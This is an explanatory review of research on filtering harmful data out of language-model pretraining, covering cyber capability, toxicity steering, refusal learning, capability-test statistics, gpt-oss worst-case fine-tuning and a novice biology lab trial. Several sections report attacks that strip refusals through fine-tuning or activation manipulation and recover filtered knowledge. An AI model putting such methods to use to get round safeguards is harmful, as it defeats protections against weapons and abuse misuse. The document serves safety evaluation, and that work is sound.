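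Opus 5 had also caught up with Mythos Preview on some measures. It earned slightly more flags on ExploitBench (10.14 compared with 9.90) and scored on slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets. Mythos Preview stayed ahead on harder parts of the tests. It produced full Firefox exploits in 71% of attempts, compared with 52% for Opus 5, and got 12 top scores on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Still, Anthropic had intentionally not trained Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and this public model was close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public less than four months earlier.

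Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had predicted in May, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that models as capable as Mythos would probably become widely available within 6 to 12 months. They added that as recently as February, the strongest models could barely write exploits even with most defences switched off. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times using the intended vulnerability, while Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times.

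The weights of Claude models are not public, so attackers could not have fine-tuned them to restore the missing cyber skill. Much of that skill returned anyway because Anthropic kept making its models better at programming. A developer could keep a public model's cyber skill low by also limiting its programming skill, but customers would then lose an ability they pay for.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, one of its most restricted models, does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including the ones where Opus 5 had nearly caught up with the earlier Mythos 5. If Opus models keep following a few months behind, leaving cyber tasks out of training may only delay the public release of a given level of cyber skill. That delay could still give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities that the restricted models find.

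Anthropic could directly measure the effect of leaving out cyber tasks by post-training two copies of the same pretrained model, one with cyber tasks and one with an equal amount of other programming practice, and testing both without safeguards. If the copy trained without cyber tasks wrote far fewer exploits but fixed bugs just as well, leaving those tasks out would be a useful way to limit this misuse. If the two copies scored about the same, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would need another explanation.

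## Whether a model must see harmful material to handle it safely

Filtering harmful material out of training data could make a model less safe in some ways, because the model may not recognise such material later. It might fail to refuse a harmful request, or be of little use to a moderator looking for hate speech. Experiments on toxic language support this concern, but an experiment on medical knowledge mostly doesn't.

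### Toxic language

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text filtered in different ways. An automatic tool scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic (obscene, insulting or threatening), and the researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it identified toxic text.

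| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in toxic writing | Change in identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Filtering out toxic text made the models worse at identifying it, but this loss was small compared with the drop in how much toxic text they wrote. Having less training data may explain some of the loss, but it can't explain all of it, because removing the least toxic documents also left less data and yet improved identification. Longpre and colleagues recommend this second filter to developers who want a model for detecting toxicity.

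In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied attempts to suppress toxicity after pretraining. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering. Steering finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic text from other text, and shifts the activity toward the non-toxic side as the model writes.

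The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means worse general language ability.

| Treatment | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
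| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Stronger steering also damages the 4chan model's general ability more, so it is fairer to compare models with similar losses. The 4chan model under medium steering has a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, compared with 19.8 at a loss of 2.88 for the clean model under strong steering.

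Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model represents rare concepts less distinctly. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, steering away from toxicity would also remove much of the informality. In a tiny test network, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as its share of the training data rose.

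With more than 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective again, and ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained little from the toxic data. Anyone who downloaded the weights could also leave out the steering and get a more toxic model than one trained only on clean text.

### Refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford tested whether models can learn to refuse questions about a subject that a filter removed from their training data. They fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer general requests normally. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the experiment three times with different random seeds.

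The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse general requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly, and the model trained that way refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

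Rathi and Radford think that refusing is easy after token filtering because the model only has to distinguish words it has learned from words it hasn't. This might also explain the poor result for document filtering, since the documents left after filtering still contained many medical words.

If this is right, the model should be poor at distinguishing between topics that were filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but they did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out virology could therefore probably train a model to refuse the whole subject, but might not be able to train it to answer questions about flu vaccines while refusing questions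 about making flu more dangerous.

Rathi and Radford suggest a separate, fully capable version of the model for trusted users who need the missing knowledge. A developer could make this version by training the model on the missing material.

### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text. In one example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned these dialogues into educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

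They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this data. After ordinary safety training, all the models they compared refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which can weaken refusals, and tested them again:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
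| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the models slightly more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues suggest this happened because the models had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The researchers also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining, then steered the model away from text likely to produce the tag. Combined with the rewritten data, this reduced the compliance rate to 8.4%.

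These percentages measure willingness to answer harmful requests, so a model that answers 43.8% of them could be less dangerous than one that answers 38.8%, if it knows less about the subjects involved. The table also reports results as each kind of data is added to the previous ones, so it doesn't show how well moral education would work alone.

The timing of this data may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that introducing this kind of data at the start of pretraining, or a fifth of the way through, made models more robust to the same kind of maths fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also adds synthetic documents to the usual data to improve a model's behaviour. It reports only a marginal effect on general abilities and no obvious need to filter the rest of the data for this purpose.

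### Manners and facts

The results on toxicity and medicine may be compatible, because toxicity depends largely on how words are used, while weapons knowledge consists largely of facts. A model trained on polite text has still seen most of the words in an insult, so it has to learn how context makes them insulting. If a model has never seen the name of a laboratory technique, the name is a sign that the question is about something unfamiliar.

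Rathi and Radford tested this explanation by trying to separate neurology from infectious disease, and the difficulty of doing so supports it. But none of these studies filtered both toxicity and a body of facts out of the same model. They also measured different things, since Longpre and colleagues tested identification while Rathi and Radford mainly tested refusal.

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three models complied with most harmful requests after being fine-tuned on 300 harmful coding examples. Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so the information was still inside the models even though it no longer led them to refuse. Keeping harmful text in pretraining so that a model can recognise it may therefore do little to protect an open-weight model.

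The other complication is that a model may be able to work out missing facts from those it has. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented medical world where drugs cause good or bad outcomes. Some training sentences went from a drug to its outcome, and others went from an outcome to a drug that causes it. The researchers treated sentences as harmful only if they started from a bad outcome and named a drug to cause it. Sentences that start from the drug are useful warnings about side effects.

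Researchers removed the harmful sentences from the training data, trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful questions. Attacks that manipulated the model's responses still produced harmful answers 31% of the time, and 43% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data. The model had apparently learned from harmless examples how to reverse a statement, and could do the same with statements about side effects. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings was less effective than removing them, with rates of 43% before the fine-tuning and 62% after. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

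Filtering therefore keeps a dangerous fact from a model only if the model can't infer that fact from the remaining data. Real weapons knowledge is probably harder to infer than a reversed sentence. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on threat questions with the options hidden, even though they had trained on plenty of ordinary science. More capable models might infer more.

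Li, Tang and colleagues got better results by keeping the data that had been filtered out and inserting a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each stretch of text. This reduced the two attack figures to 8% and 2% without lowering accuracy. They also tested the method on real web text, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. The model caught 91% of unsafe responses when the verdicts were added in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80% when they were added only in post-training.

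That is good evidence that labelled examples help a model recognise harm, but the protection again depended on the developer's control. When the researchers removed the safeguards a company can apply to its own fine-tuning service, the success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples rose from 7% to 79.5%.

### Who decides what is harmful?

The same methods could remove facts and opinions that a government dislikes. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". Censored text can also affect models whose developers apply no political filter. Western models withhold some information when users write in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute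 to the Chinese government's influence on the available training text.

Ball and Hackemann note that censoring a model by filtering its training data takes far more computing and expertise than adding hidden instructions to a chatbot, but they also consider it the deepest form of control. Filtering may even work better for censorship than for blocking weapons knowledge, because people who have never heard of a massacre don't know to ask about it. Someone who wants a missing laboratory technique may know what to look for and can give the model a paper about it.

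One reply is that outsiders can check a filter if its criteria are narrow and public. Anyone reading a list of virology terms can see whether it includes the names of politicians or protests. Toxicity is harder to define narrowly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether data is harmful depends on context.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, did such a check by running four published filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. That figure probably doesn't apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately included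 many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish their word lists and how often those lists flag different groups. Maini and colleagues propose a safety report card for every training dataset, showing the distribution of its harm scores and how often it contains phrases from 14 categories of harm. A report card on the finished dataset wouldn't necessarily show which political views a filter had removed, so outsiders would also need the filter's criteria or a sample of the discarded text.

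Publication helps only if someone can act on what it reveals. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that disclosure rules don't solve the problem when the state is the censor or the developer is beyond the law's reach, so they also want tests that can detect suppressed information without the developer's cooperation, and enough competing models to give people a choice.

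## What capability tests can show about a filtered model

If a filtered model does badly on a test of a dangerous skill, the filter may have worked. But the model may also have refused to answer, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the test may have measured something other than the skill. Testers can check each of these explanations separately:

| Explanation for a low score | What would rule it out |
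|---|---|
| The model declined | A version trained not to refuse still scores low |
| The testers tried too weakly | The score stays low however many tools, attempts and rounds of fine-tuning they add |
| The test measured something else | The score is also low in other formats, and people or models known to have the skill score well |
| The ability is absent | The model succeeds after brief fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the answers |

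O'Brien and colleagues ran the last check by fine-tuning models on Wikipedia articles. This brought back the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but not the knowledge that filtering had removed.

Testers can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may still find a better way to elicit it. They can only make other explanations for a low score unlikely. To attribute the low score to the filter, they also need an unfiltered model that does well on the same test with the same effort, since many models score badly on dangerous tasks without any filtering.

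### How small a drop a test can detect

Suppose that a test has 500 questions with four options each. A model that guesses will get about 25% right, give or take some luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{500}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. About 95% of guessing models would score between 21.2% and 28.8%.

A score in that range doesn't prove ignorance. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

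$$k + 0.25\,(1-k).$$

With $k$ at 5%, this comes to 28.75%. A model that knows 25 of the 500 answers is therefore hard to distinguish from one that knows none, which could matter if an attacker needs those 25 answers.

Comparing two models is harder, because luck affects both scores. If the unfiltered model scores 35% on this 500-question test and the filtered one scores 25%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points. A measured drop has to be at least 5.6 points to be statistically significant, and the true drop has to be about 8 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Anthropic's filter lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions by 2.9 points. A single run would probably miss a drop that small, and detecting it reliably would take about 4,000 questions.

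Testers can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the models question by question, since both answer the same ones. If one model is right and the other wrong on 100 of the 500 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points. But even two models trained on the same data will differ a little by chance. Testers need several training runs on each dataset to account for this variation, because adding questions doesn't reduce it.

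### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the WMDP biology test by always picking the longest answer. Their filtered models scored lower than that on the full test, so we can learn almost nothing about the models' knowledge of biology from those scores alone.

To find the questions with shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. The best one's training data was reportedly collected before the test came out, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left 868.

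| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered with word list only | Filtered with word list, plus classifier in final part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| The 405 removed | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| The 868 kept | 43% | 35% | 34% |

The shortcuts raised every model's score but had less effect on the estimate of how well filtering works. On the full test, the two filters removed 46% and 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. On the 868 remaining questions, they removed 47% and 51%.

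Some of the removed questions probably did test knowledge. One is about how influenza viruses copy themselves, and a model with knowledge of the subject might recognise the correct description without seeing the question. This would explain why filtering lowered scores most on the removed questions. If those questions had only rewarded tricks such as picking the longest answer, filtering biology out of the training data should have had little effect on their scores.

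The version of the test with hidden options avoids these shortcuts in another way. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. For each possible answer, they then calculated the average log probability per token,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid \text{question},\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Without the averaging, short answers would have an advantage, because every extra token lowers the total. This version could underestimate a model that knows a fact but would word it differently.

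Testing the models with and without visible answer options made one of the attacks easier to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues manipulated the models' internal activity so that the models answered 32 practice questions correctly. This also raised the filtered models' scores on new questions, but only when the options were visible. The researchers suspect that the attack produced general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Stronger elicitation can therefore raise a score without uncovering hidden knowledge.

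Even without shortcuts, the WMDP questions still test recall and not practical skill.

### How far OpenAI could push its own filtered model

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model, gpt-oss, for hazardous biological knowledge, and roughly halved several collections of biology text. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the model's two versions (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model further, first to stop refusing and then to do well on biology tasks using a web browser.

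One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Someone who saw only the first result might have wrongly attributed that score to the filter.

The model still did much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. One test of this skill uses 52 procedures that scientists carried out themselves and that aren't available online. The scientists described what happens when a step goes wrong, and the model had to identify the error. This task is closer to practical help than a multiple-choice question, but it is still a written test.

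The retrained model was slightly better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the "High" level either, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

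The cybersecurity results show that a test can measure something other than hacking knowledge. The model never refused these tasks, and training it on hacking challenges barely helped. Many of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits and giving up too early. If a model fails for these reasons, its score is weak evidence of whether it knows how to hack.

Wallace and colleagues also looked for an effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data. They compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After training both models not to refuse, they found that the two did about equally well on biology.

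This is weak evidence against filtering. The comparison was not controlled, because the models differed in other ways. Halving the data is also a small change. In the earlier worked example, where each tenfold increase in examples adds 12 points, halving them lowers the score by only $12 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 3.6$ points. OpenAI had also reused its filter for weapons knowledge from GPT-4o, an earlier model, so o4-mini's data may have gone through that filter too.

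Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. A browser can supply facts that a filter has removed, so these scores measure the model's performance with web access rather than its own knowledge. Wallace and colleagues did not put the filtered documents back into training, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable. Their study helps estimate what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, but not how much the filter contributed to the result.

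### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, with the developers' safety classifiers off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received training only in safety and how to use language models.

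The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus common in gene therapy. Together they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not significant.

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

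Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

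By then, leading models were beating experts on some written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the novices didn't benefit more:

- Experts write the test questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong.
- Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group requested materials for the DNA task sooner than the others, but got them right about equally often.
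- Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.
- Many people may not have used the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although judging the health of cells is partly visual. But those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

Models can also help real attackers more than a trial like this suggests, because an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more experience or a newer model. But Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

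The trial included no filtered model, but its results suggest that the same drop in test scores could affect novices and experts differently. If filtering makes a model wrong more often, an expert may notice and correct the mistakes, while a novice may waste weeks on them. Test scores could therefore understate how well filtering protects against novices. But if poor technique would have stopped novices anyway, filtering could make no practical difference to them.

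### Tests that would break the law

For some harms, testing the model can be a crime. A British Home Office minister wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or put them at significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse images online, warned in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently producing criminal images.

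The UK has since passed a law that could solve this problem. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the government create a legal defence for authorised people who test whether technology can produce such material. The defence could also cover fake intimate images of adults, so it could protect people who test undressing tools. The government can attach conditions and make it a crime to break them. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

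The testing defence in section 111 protects nobody until the government makes regulations and authorises testers. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether it has done so. The same Act makes it an offence to possess, adapt or supply an AI model optimised to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to a government factsheet on the Act (2026), the testing defence could allow approved organisations to possess such models to find out what they can do.

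Authorised testers could directly measure how often a model produces a prohibited image, instead of relying on a proxy such as an image of a child wearing glasses. They could then use that rate to estimate how many queries an abuser would need. They would still need to test an unfiltered version of the same model to find out how much of the difficulty came from the filter.

### A trial of the filter itself

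A more conclusive experiment would start by training two models at the scale of today's leading ones, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with everything else kept the same. The developer would make versions of both that don't refuse requests, and give them the same tools and fine-tuning budget. Unpublished tests would show whether the unfiltered model had the harmful ability in the first place, and whether the filtered one had kept its knowledge of harmless biology.

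The developer would then randomly assign novices to use the internet alone, the internet with the filtered model, or the internet with the unfiltered model. The novices would do harmless laboratory work like that in Hong and colleagues' trial, and the main result would be how many finished.

This would take many more people than the 153 in that trial. If 12% of people finished the task with the unfiltered model and 6% with the filtered one, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 350 people in each group, or more than 1,000 in total. An easier task would need fewer. About 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Hong and colleagues saw in growing cells, but that task is much further from the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

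Training a second model is the other large cost. Restarting from a saved point partway through pretraining would be cheaper, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering is much less effective when it starts late. Roland and colleagues' removable modules could provide both versions from a single training run, but the result would then apply to modules rather than filtering.

A test that compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one also needs a group of people who have only the internet. If the unfiltered model doesn't help people more than the internet does, there is no measurable added help for filtering to remove, and similar results for the two models wouldn't show whether filtering works.
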